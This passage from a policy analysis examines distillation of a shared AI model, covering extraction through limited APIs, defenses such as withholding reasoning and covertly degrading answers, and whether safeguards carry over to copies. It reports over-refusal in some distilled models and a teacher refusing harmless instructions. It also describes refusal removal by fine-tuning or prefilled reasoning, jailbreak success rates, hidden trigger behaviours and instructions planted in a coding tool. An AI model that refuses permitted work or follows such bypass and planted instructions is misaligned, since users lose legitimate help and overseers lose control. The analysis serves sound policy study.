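Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much a partial list leaves open. Suppose the interface shows relative scores for the K likeliest tokens in a vocabulary of V. Each hidden token could have any score up to the lowest one shown, τ. The combined probability of the hidden tokens can then be anything from zero to

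U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ),

where Z is the sum of e^score over the tokens shown. Take the earlier example, in which "water" has probability 0.7, "food" 0.2 and "milk" 0.1. An interface that showed scores only for "water" and "food" would leave the probability of "milk" anywhere between 0 and 0.2/(0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.18. For a small Qwen model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, U averaged 0.91 when the interface showed 20 tokens and 0.81 when it showed 100. These are worst cases. With 20 tokens shown, the hidden ones actually had a combined probability of 0.18 on average.

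A short list therefore hides a lot about the probabilities but doesn't necessarily protect the skill. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a 600-million-weight Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, which raised its score from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. They then tried to pass this gain from the fine-tuned model (the teacher) to a copy of the original model (the student). A student given only the most likely tokens at each position in math prompts reached 8.8 percent, closing 12 percent of the gap. A student given complete probabilities reached 26.9 percent, closing 56 percent. A student trained instead on 2,000 of the teacher's written solutions, without any probabilities, reached 43.0 percent, closing 96 percent. The first two students had none of the teacher's solutions to learn from, which is probably why they did so much worse. In a similar test on programming, the short list and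 the complete probabilities each closed about 45 percent of the gap, and written solutions closed all of it.

An interface has to return text to be useful, so hiding probabilities takes away little that a distiller needs. Adding them to the written solutions raised the student's score only from 43.0 to 45.7 percent. Both models were tiny and started from the same weights, which makes copying easier than it would be for a member. Still, the joint project would have little reason to show probabilities. Hiding them blocks the on-policy methods that need the teacher's probabilities for text the student generates, and most users would not notice. The change would mainly affect software that uses probabilities to estimate how reliable the model's answers are.

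### Withholding the reasoning

Jiang compared nine defenses with the same Qwen teacher and student as in the experiment on worked solutions. The training prompts covered math, programming and general instructions. The table shows the strongest version of each kind of defense. A judge model scored conversation from 1 to 10, and the other scores are percentages. The last column, calculated from the losses Jiang reports, gives the accuracy of the math answers an honest user would receive.

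| Defense | Student: math | Student: programming | Student: conversation | Teacher: math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Reword answers as freely as possible | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| Make 30 percent of answers wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
| Cut answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
| Delete the reasoning | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |

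Deleting the reasoning was the only restriction that lowered any of the student's scores by more than about 7 percent, and it did so only in mathematics. It had no effect on programming, perhaps because finished code already shows the method.

The math result makes this defense look stronger, and its drawbacks larger, than they would be in practice. Jiang notes that the student ended up worse than before training. A distiller who saw that would discard the data and keep the original model, so the real protection is smaller than it appears in the table. And if the student's starting score, which the comparison omits, was already close to 68, the other defenses had almost nothing to protect.

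The teacher's fall to 12.6 percent is also odd. Jiang attributes it to the loss of reasoning, but describes the defense as deleting text after the teacher has finished, which should not make a correct final answer wrong. The deletion probably damaged many answers, and if so, the student trained on damaged answers too. A commercial reasoning model can keep its accuracy by reasoning in private and showing only its answer. Honest users then lose the chance to check the reasoning, which can matter to an engineer or a judge as much as the answer does.

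Some companies compromise by showing a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI does this for its o-series models, and Anthropic did it for Claude 4, according to Libon and colleagues. Neither Libon and colleagues nor Jiang trained a student on summaries, so it is unclear how much protection they give. To work, a summary presumably has to leave out real content, since free rewording had no effect in Jiang's test. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) also reports limited effects from an earlier method that deleted a trace's self-talk and moved each conclusion ahead of its reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn in their advisory that distillers have sometimes extracted reasoning that providers meant to keep private.

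### Using a bare answer as a reward

Student models learn little from final answers alone. When Ma and colleagues trained three small students on only the final answers to GSM8K problems, none scored above 6.1 percent. The same students scored between 30.1 and 74.9 percent when trained on full traces.

But a distiller can also use an answer to grade the student model's attempts. Suppose a member's engineers ask for the maximum load on a beam, and the joint project's model returns "42 kilonewtons" with no explanation. The member can then reward the student for every attempt that ends in that answer. This reinforces the reasoning in those attempts, even though the joint project's model returned no reasoning.

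Jiang suggests that this could recover part of the lost skill but did not test it. DeepSeek's experiments offer indirect evidence. A Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored about two thirds as high on AIME as the same model trained on R1's traces. The teacher's mistakes do limited damage when answers are numbers, because a student's wrong answer earns a reward only if it matches the teacher's wrong answer. Lucky guesses are far more common on yes-or-no questions, so the rewards are less reliable.

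Learning from rewards takes more computation than imitation and requires a student that already solves some of the problems. Hiding the reasoning would therefore hold back members with weak models and few chips much more than it would hold back the United States.

### Antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues published in 2025, leaves the reasoning visible but changes how the teacher picks its words. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. It works out which small change to the stand-in's weights would make it worse at a task, and then compares two versions, one with that change and one with the opposite change. A token that is likelier under the worse version gets a positive score, Δ, because training on it would push a student in the same harmful direction. The teacher then samples its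 next token with probabilities proportional to

p(token)^(1/T) × exp(λΔ),

where p is the teacher's normal probability, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defense. In the example with the tablet, at temperature 1, suppose λΔ is 1 for "milk" and 0 for the other two tokens. The probability of "milk" then rises from 10 to 23 percent.

Libon and colleagues reproduced the original test, in which a 3-billion-weight Llama model learned from a 7-billion-weight teacher. At the strongest setting they considered practical, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 20 points, to 70 percent. They reported that the student's accuracy fell by about 40 percent, to below its score before distillation. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost as much accuracy barely affected the student, so the method hurts a distiller more than simple randomness would.

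This makes the output much worse for honest users, who get a wrong answer about three times in ten instead of about once in ten. The text often contains stray words or long repetitions, and a judge model used by Ma and colleagues rated its overall quality 2.71 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for normal traces. The provider also has to run the stand-in model twice for every token.

The original test assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever the model returns. Libon and colleagues tested the same defense without that assumption. Simple cleaning of the text, which requires no extra queries, raised the student above its starting score at every practical setting. With at least twice as many queries as questions, the distiller could ask again after a wrong answer. At the three weakest of the five settings, its student then did almost as well as one trained on undefended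 text. Adding one input feature, which some commercial interfaces offer and others have removed, made this true at all five settings with the larger query budgets.

Libon and colleagues conclude that a claim about a defense means little unless it specifies the distiller's query budget, data budget and interface profile. The interface profile covers what a user may send, what the provider does to the output, and what the user gets back. They worry that companies and governments will rely on defenses tested only against weak distillers. A member state would be well supplied in all three respects, with a national quota, a constant flow of new questions from its officials, and a vote on how the interface works.

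Worse answers also create pressure for larger quotas, because an official who gets a wrong answer will ask again. If each attempt succeeds independently 70 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, a correct answer takes 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 attempts on average instead of 1.11. Officials would need a quota about 29 percent larger to do the same work, and a distiller in the same government could use the extra queries too. When Libon and colleagues gave the distiller only as many queries as an honest user would need, the student model recovered almost completely at the stronger settings.

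### Rewriting the traces

Ma and colleagues avoid most of the loss in accuracy by letting the teacher answer normally and having a second model rewrite the trace. The second model has to keep the final answer and the sense of the argument while making the text bad for training. They used an automated search to find its instruction, which asks for formal, densely technical language. The table gives students' scores on GSM8K, in percent.

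| Student | Trained on full traces | Trained on rewritten traces | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |

These students learned little more from the rewritten traces than from bare answers. On the harder problems of the MATH collection, the Qwen student's score fell from 44.2 to 13.7 percent. Jiang's rewording had no such effect, probably because the rewriter there was meant to preserve the information, not spoil it. Jiang's student was also stronger, but Ma and colleagues found that the method still harmed students with 4 and 8 billion weights.

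The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K even rose from 88.8 to 91.6 percent, because the rewriter corrected some mistakes. But the rewriter had about 120 billion weights and the teacher only 7 billion. The joint project's model would presumably be the best its members had, so they could not count on a stronger model to rewrite its answers. Tests with equally large models are therefore more relevant, and in those the defense still worked, though less dramatically. When teacher and rewriter both had 7 billion weights, the teacher's accuracy was 88.1 percent and the Llama student with 3 billion weights reached 30.2 percent. When both had 120 billion, the teacher's accuracy fell from 93.5 to 93.3 percent, and the same student reached 19.9 percent instead of 54.5.

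The main drawback for honest users is that the rewritten traces are harder to read. The judge model's readability score fell only from 3.96 to 3.73 out of 5, but a language model handles jargon better than most officials do, and the winning instruction is explicitly meant to make the text obscure to non-specialists. The project would also need chips and time to rewrite every trace.

Ma and colleagues tested two methods a distiller might use in response: rewording the traces and giving more weight to their most informative steps. Both made the student worse. But the rewording tool dated from 2021, and a member could try a much stronger model. All the students learned by imitation, so the results don't apply to a member that ignores the trace and uses the final answer as a reward.

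The same technique can watermark a student instead of making it worse. The rewriter hides an arbitrary pairing of a trigger and a reply in 10 percent of the traces, and a student trained on these traces tends to give that reply when somebody enters the trigger. With 20 test queries, the check recognized such students in at least 99 percent of trials and wrongly flagged a model that had not been trained on the traces in at most 2 percent. With five queries, it missed the 3-billion-weight Llama student almost half the time. Three attempts to remove the watermark failed, and each lowered the student's accuracy. A watermark does not make distillation less effective, and it can only provide evidence afterwards, if somebody can query the member's model. Honest officials would also see a meaningless statement in one trace out of ten.

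### Secretly altered answers

The American agencies recommend the more aggressive measure of subtly changing answers. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* lists this among three immediate steps in the September advisory, along with better detection and more intelligence sharing. According to Help Net Security, a provider can respond to a suspected distiller by limiting the depth of the reasoning, varying the steps to a correct conclusion, or making the style inconsistent. It can also switch the suspect to a weaker model without notice. Once it has confirmed the distillation, it can secretly alter the answers.

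The reports differ on how sure a provider must be before it alters answers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, refers to "high-confidence" malicious requests, while Help Net Security refers to confirmed activity and MeriTalk refers to suspicion. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which would add controlled noise to outputs and make them less accurate. Jiang thinks this would require an impractically large amount of noise for text.

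Companies already use some covert measures. Libon and colleagues report that a 2026 leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed a feature that silently adds descriptions of invented tools to some sessions. A company risks little by deceiving an anonymous account that has broken its contract. Deceiving a member of a joint project is riskier, because the member owns a share of the model and may base medical, legal or military decisions on its answers.

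False alarms would be much more serious here than in monitoring alone. If the project altered every flagged answer in the earlier example of a million officials, eleven out of twelve altered answers would go to people with honest questions. Those people might also be harmed more than the distiller. In Jiang's test, making 30 percent of the answers wrong cut the teacher's math accuracy from 78.4 to 60.0 percent, while the student's fell only from 67.8 to 66.6 percent.

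It is also unclear who could authorize changes to the model's answers, because MacAskill's draft treaty doesn't explicitly give anyone that authority. If this counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could use its majority to degrade any other member's answers. If it counted as a major decision, the United States could block the measure whenever it was the suspect. A formal vote would also warn the suspect, since it would be one of the members. The members could hand the decision to a small security office, but then a few officials could secretly give a government bad advice through the model.

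Help Net Security adds that safety researchers and outside evaluators should be told when a model changes. A company can do this without alerting the distiller. In a joint project, many of the evaluators would probably work for member governments, so telling them could alert a member suspected of distillation.

The altered answers might not stay secret. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect countermeasures. A member could do the same with questions whose answers it knows. If the model normally gets 90 percent of them right and the altered version gets 70 percent, about 40 questions would distinguish the two about 95 percent of the time. A distiller knows which of its requests look suspicious and can test those, but an honest ministry may not know that the project has flagged it.

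Once members knew that the project could alter answers, each would have reason to doubt any surprising or inconvenient answer, even if the project had never altered one. They could check important answers against another model, preferably one they controlled. The policy would therefore give members more reason to build the kind of national model it was meant to prevent.

The project could instead refuse suspicious requests openly. Open refusals would show a distiller which of its prompts had been caught, which is presumably why the agencies prefer secrecy. But an honest official whose request was refused would know to ask elsewhere.

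## Would a copy keep the limits the members agreed on?

Under MacAskill's plan, members would vote on the goals and constraints built into the joint project's model. They might require it to refuse to help design weapons, to favor no member over another, or to lack certain skills. But a member that distilled the model would hold the weights of the resulting student model and could retrain it without asking anyone. The limits would survive only if they passed to the student and the member then left them in place.

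### Tests of the accused developers' models

In its February 2026 statement, Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". Two sentences later it says only that such models are unlikely to retain them, and it gives no test of either claim. The weaker claim is plausible, partly because some safeguards are separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. Providers run these alongside the model, so distillation doesn't copy them.

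Government testers have since measured safeguards in models from developers accused of distillation. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working software exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. According to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of openly malicious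 requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

These safeguards exist but are weaker than American ones, and we can't tell from the tests whether distillation weakened them. CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with only the refusals trained into the model. Z.ai also decided how much safety training to do. Developers can add limits too. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A member state could likewise replace the project's rules with its own.

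### Refusals after fine-tuning

A student model can learn refusals from a teacher's text only if the text contains them, and a distiller who wants skills has little reason to keep refusals in the training data. The student's tendency to refuse then comes mostly from its own earlier training, and fine-tuning can weaken it even when the new data is harmless.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small models on ordinary instructions. A Llama student's rate of harmful answers on one safety test rose from 12 to 40 percent, and a Gemma student's rate on another rose from 16 to 51 percent. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same instructions without a teacher raised its rate to 53 percent, so the teacher was not the main cause in Gemma's case. Gemma's rate rose only to 19 percent when the researchers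 left out the formatting markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. A member could therefore weaken its student's refusals without meaning to.

Even deliberately copying a model's refusals can fail. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three open models on the responses. On a separate set of jailbreaks, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1 percent of the time. Gemma's rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 percent after training and Qwen's from 5.7 to 8.3 percent, while Llama's small rise was not statistically significant. A judge model classed a third of o1-mini's responses as borderline, meaning they discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. Removing those responses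 from the training data reduced the damage and left two of the three models safer than before training.

Other tests had more mixed results. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked private information less often than ordinary instruction-trained models, but refused 32 percent of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5 percent for the ordinary models. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), the students trained on R1's text were about 2 percent less accurate than their base models at identifying risky content, but gave somewhat fewer harmful responses. A developer can also transfer safeguards with a method designed to do so. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its student learned the safety behavior without this excessive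 caution.

Whether a member's copy refused dangerous requests would therefore depend mainly on what the member wanted. Because holders of the weights can also train refusals away, CAISI warns that its results for open-weight models show only how easily prompts alone can cause misuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning from an 8-billion-weight student of R1 effectively determined whether it refused. Whoever runs such a model can write that sentence for it, which removes some refusals with less effort than training.

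### Skills the teacher never shows

A skill that the teacher doesn't display is much harder to copy. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by suppressing skills in a teacher and testing whether its students could recover them. In their language experiment, they trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. They suppressed its Korean with standard "unlearning" methods, which fine-tune a model to do badly at one thing while preserving the rest. They then trained a new model of the same design, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's token probabilities.

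Lee and colleagues tested whether the Korean was really gone by training both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The suppressed model regained the language quickly, so its weights had evidently kept most of the ability. The student learned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on Korean. A second experiment suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. The best suppression method left the teacher with 80 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 percent on multiplication and division, and its student was again slow to relearn the suppressed skills. A method that separated the skills less cleanly, with 62 percent accuracy on the kept skills and 6.8 percent on the suppressed ones, produced a student that was less resistant to relearning.

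In a comparison more relevant to a member state, Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to match an English-only model until the two produced nearly identical outputs. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. Distillation kept the skill out only when the student had not already learned it. If a member started from an open-weight model, its copy would keep whatever ability that model already had in the forbidden subject.

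Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it through distillation. The student starts with the weights

θ = (1 − α)θₛ + αβN,

where θₛ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to erase and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 the student is the suppressed model itself, and with α and β both at 1 it is entirely random. More erasure made the skill harder to relearn but required more training to repair the rest. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. They also tested it on a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, using questions about biology and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. It slowed relearning there too, but general knowledge scores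 fell by about 5 percent, which they attribute to a short repair phase.

The joint project could distill its own suppressed model into a fresh one before locking the weights, to make suppressed skills harder to restore. Ordinary suppression would be enough while the weights stayed locked, because a member with output access can't retrain the joint model. But if six founders decrypted the weights, or a thief obtained them in usable form, retraining an ordinarily suppressed model could bring back a skill within a few hundred steps.

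The protection applies only to learning from the joint model. In Lee and colleagues' tests, even the model trained without Korean began to learn it once it received Korean text. A member with its own weapons laboratory or cyber agency could train its student on data from that organization, and the general skills the student had already copied would probably make this easier.

### Kimi K3's missing exploits

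Kimi K3 may be a case of a skill that didn't transfer because it was filtered out of the teacher model's answers. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models, with their external safeguards switched off, gained full control of the program for 20 flaws on average, and K3 did so for none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, and that Anthropic's classifiers had kept advanced attack techniques out of them. Anthropic's account that Zhipu gave up collecting Fable's cybersecurity answers fits this explanation.

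But nobody has tested the explanation, and GLM-5.2 is some evidence against it. CAISI rated its overall ability as similar to that of an American model released six months earlier, and its cyber ability as similar to that of one released four months earlier. If blocked answers had left a gap in its training, its cyber ability should have lagged further than its overall ability. Building exploits also draws on general programming ability, which no classifier can block without making the model useless to programmers. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, so withholding answers may have limited its attack skills but did not eliminate them.

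### Traits carried by numbers

Outputs can also carry traits that no reader would notice in them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with strings of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favorite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

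The effect was reliable mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. One hypothesis is that tokens are entangled inside a model, so that making a certain number more likely also makes "cat" more likely. A different model would have different accidental links. A member state could not start from the joint project's locked base model, so such transfer to its copy would be mostly ruled out, unless the project had built its model from an open-weight one, which the state could also use.

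Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even between identical models. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, was strongest at a certain add-on size, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions before each conversation. One student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13 percent with no instructions, close to its starting rate of 9 percent. The researchers could not examine OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

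Knowledge may leak in a similar way, which would weaken the protection for withheld skills. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models on science test questions, and trained student models on number strings the teachers generated. A small Qwen student's score on one test rose from 50 to 56 percent, but fell to 47 percent when the numbers came from an ordinary teacher. On a harder test, the same student gained 3.5 points, but numbers from an ordinary teacher also raised its score by 2 points. Teachers and students came from the same model families, and gains this small would not give a member a dangerous skill.

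### Leanings in ordinary answers

Ordinary text seems to carry a teacher's general leanings further than numbers do. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of a Qwen model, one more willing to accept harm to people to complete its task and one less willing. Both answered the same science and knowledge questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. They trained students with other base models on these answers, then tested the students in scenarios where a business goal conflicted with human safety. A student based on IBM's Granite model avoided harm in 52 percent of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and 28 percent after learning from the other. For a student from an older Qwen generation, the figures were 59 and 31 percent.

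Much of this influence came from about 2 percent of the tokens, those where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving them out of training cut the gap by 59 percent for Granite and 29 percent for Qwen. Having another model reword the answers did not eliminate the gap. But the transfer was weaker from a pair of Mistral teachers, and students did not consistently become more or less likely to refuse harmful requests in either case.

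A joint model that its members had trained to be cautious might therefore pass some caution to a copy. A model that favored the interests of the country that did most of the training might pass on that bias too, though this is an extrapolation, because Tang and Yen tested attitudes to harm and not national loyalty. The copy's new owner could change either trait with further training. Further training raised the less cautious Granite student's harm avoidance from 28 to 66 percent, a bigger change than the choice of teacher had made. A different kind of training, also meant to improve safety, cut it to 4 percent.

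A copy trained only on a model's text is less likely to pick up secret behavior that appears only on a cue. Mansurov and colleagues trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and the teachers did so at least 99 percent of the time. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary answers refused about 1 percent of such requests, roughly the same as before that training. Students trained to match the teachers' token probabilities on ordinary prompts refused 57.5 percent on average, and one refused 85.5 percent. If somebody had hidden in the joint model a loyalty to one government, an interface that returned only text would tend to keep it out of the members' copies.

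The members could therefore expect withholding a skill to limit a copy more reliably than training the model to refuse. But withholding a skill denies it to everyone, and some of the most dangerous skills are also useful for defense. A hospital network, for example, needs to find the flaws in its software before an attacker does. If the project let approved security agencies use the model for such work, the model's answers would contain the skill, and those agencies' governments could train a copy on them.

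## If the weights stay locked, does the capability stay locked?

A member can gain from the joint project's model without training a copy, because it can keep using the answers it has already received. A program the model wrote still works after the project cuts off access, and a list of flaws in another country's software stays useful until somebody fixes them.

### Finished work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software. There were so many that fixing them became harder than finding them. Once the model had produced a list like that, a government could use it to repair its own systems or break into other people's without further access to the model.

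Other outputs may stop working when access ends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes a group whose methods resembled those of the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group allegedly used AI to build a system that detected when security software flagged its malware and rewrote the code until it went undetected again. Cutting off access disables such a system if it needs a model for each rewrite, but has no effect if the system already contains all the code it needs.

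A member could also have the joint model help its national laboratory build AI. Anthropic's engineers already work this way. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code they added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

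Anthropic also gives each new model the same test: speed up the code that trains a small AI model without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against assuming that real training runs would speed up by the same amount. Anthropic also sells these models, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

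Even a small part of this gain would be valuable to a member. If the joint model made a national laboratory's training code 1.5 times as fast, the laboratory could do as much training as if it had bought 50% more chips, and a rule against distillation would not prevent this.

MiniMax also used Claude this way. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, it had Claude Code write, analyze and improve software for internal use, and planted instructions meant to make the tool treat itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies don't estimate how much time this saved. CNAS reports that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. A member whose own model had that ability could continue some of the work after losing access to the joint model.

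It would still need good researchers to direct the work. Anthropic asked Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. A judge model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, compared with 23 percent for two researchers working for about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

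### What a copy still lacks

A member that relies on the joint model for this kind of help loses that help when access ends, so it has a strong reason to train a copy. It can start from a good open-weight model, as in the experiments with R1's text. The member then needs chips to run the copy, and how many depends on what it wants the copy to do.

If the million officials in the earlier example each use 20,000 tokens a day on a copy with 32 billion weights, they need about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations a day, by the standard estimate of two operations per weight for each token. One day's use therefore takes more computation than fine-tuning a student of that size on R1's answers, which takes 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Still, about 150 chips would be enough if each sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second, and most governments could get that many. If every official instead ran AI agents that used a thousand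 times as many tokens, the same copy would need about 150,000 chips. Two countries with identical copies could therefore have very different amounts of AI labor.

Improving a distilled model takes more than the teacher model's answers. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that people exaggerate how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Like Nathan Lambert, he sees a teacher's text mainly as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The developer still has to do the hard parts itself, which are building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on, checking answers reliably, and running the training efficiently. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so Beren has experience with the method but also a reason to play down its importance.

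He overstates how separate the two kinds of training are, because a teacher model can also act as the grader. According to the online journal Just Security, DeepSeek effectively used Claude as a grader.

If Beren is right that answers contribute little, a member of the joint project with only answers can't easily copy the model, but withholding answers won't hold back a capable competitor for long either. He points out that a developer without a teacher model can have its own model attempt each problem many times, train it on the correct attempts, and repeat, though this uses more computation. The developer can also pay human experts to write worked solutions, as American companies do.

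Someone who copies a model also lacks its next version. In "Keeping up with the GPTs", Epoch AI considers how a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power might compete. The developer could invent better methods, reproduce the rival's methods, or train on the rival's outputs. Only invention can put it ahead, because the other two bring it closer to what the rival already has. Improvements that both developers can use leave the tenfold gap in computing power unchanged.

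Copying also takes time. Epoch AI notes that even a follower who instantly understood a new model's design might need three months to train its own, and the leader would be making progress meanwhile. Academics trying to reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, came close in seven months. Companies that follow also have to run many experiments of their own, and at MiniMax and Zhipu these use much more computing power than the final training runs. As AI takes over more research, whoever has the most chips can run the most AI researchers.

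Epoch AI doubts that a follower would take the lead, mainly because followers are short of chips. It doesn't rule it out, because catching up makes it easier to move ahead with a new idea. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Most members of a joint project would have a similar shortage, but the United States would not, so this argument is little help in judging whether the United States could use a copy to overtake the project. Limiting chips would address that danger more directly than locking the weights.

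### Falling costs

Even if no member ever trained on the model's answers, other developers would eventually reach the same ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how this happens. A developer invests i dollars in computing for a training run. The hardware available at the time turns the money into b operations, and the training methods turn the operations into a model with performance p:

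b = f_h(i), p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As hardware and methods improve, the same money buys better performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. A given level of performance also costs less, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The largest investor reaches a new capability first. Smaller companies and eventually individuals can afford it later, but by then the largest investor has something better.

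The rates that Pilz and colleagues cite show roughly how long this takes. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year, or a factor of ten in about 22 months. A follower that can spend a tenth as much as the leader would trail by about 22 months. If distillation cut the follower's costs to a third, the lag would fall to about 11 months, and if it cut them to a fifth, to six or seven months.

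This is only an illustration. Progress in image recognition may not match progress in language models, and the calculation assumes that better methods reach everyone at once. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret, which slows the follower. Leaders also tend to increase their spending faster than others. But the example shows that distillation lets a follower afford a capability sooner than it otherwise would.

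The lead disappears when a task has a ceiling. Software for recognizing handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. Similarly, a copy that sorts tax returns almost as well as the joint model may be all a finance ministry needs. But even a small lead can be worth a lot in a contest, and Pilz and colleagues give trading and litigation as examples. A copy that finds software flaws slightly more slowly than a rival's model may find them too late.

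### How many months behind?

Epoch AI's capabilities index is the most systematic measure of the distance between leaders and followers. It combines many tests by estimating an ability C for each model and a difficulty D and slope s for each test, so that the predicted score is

1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. A large s means the score rises steeply with ability. This puts all models on one scale, even those given different tests.

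From January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, and at that rate 8 points should take

8/15 × 12 = 6.4 months.

Most of the difference between 4 and 6.4 months comes from a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times with resampled test results and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap substantially, so K2.6 could count as having caught up despite its lower score. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose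 to six months.

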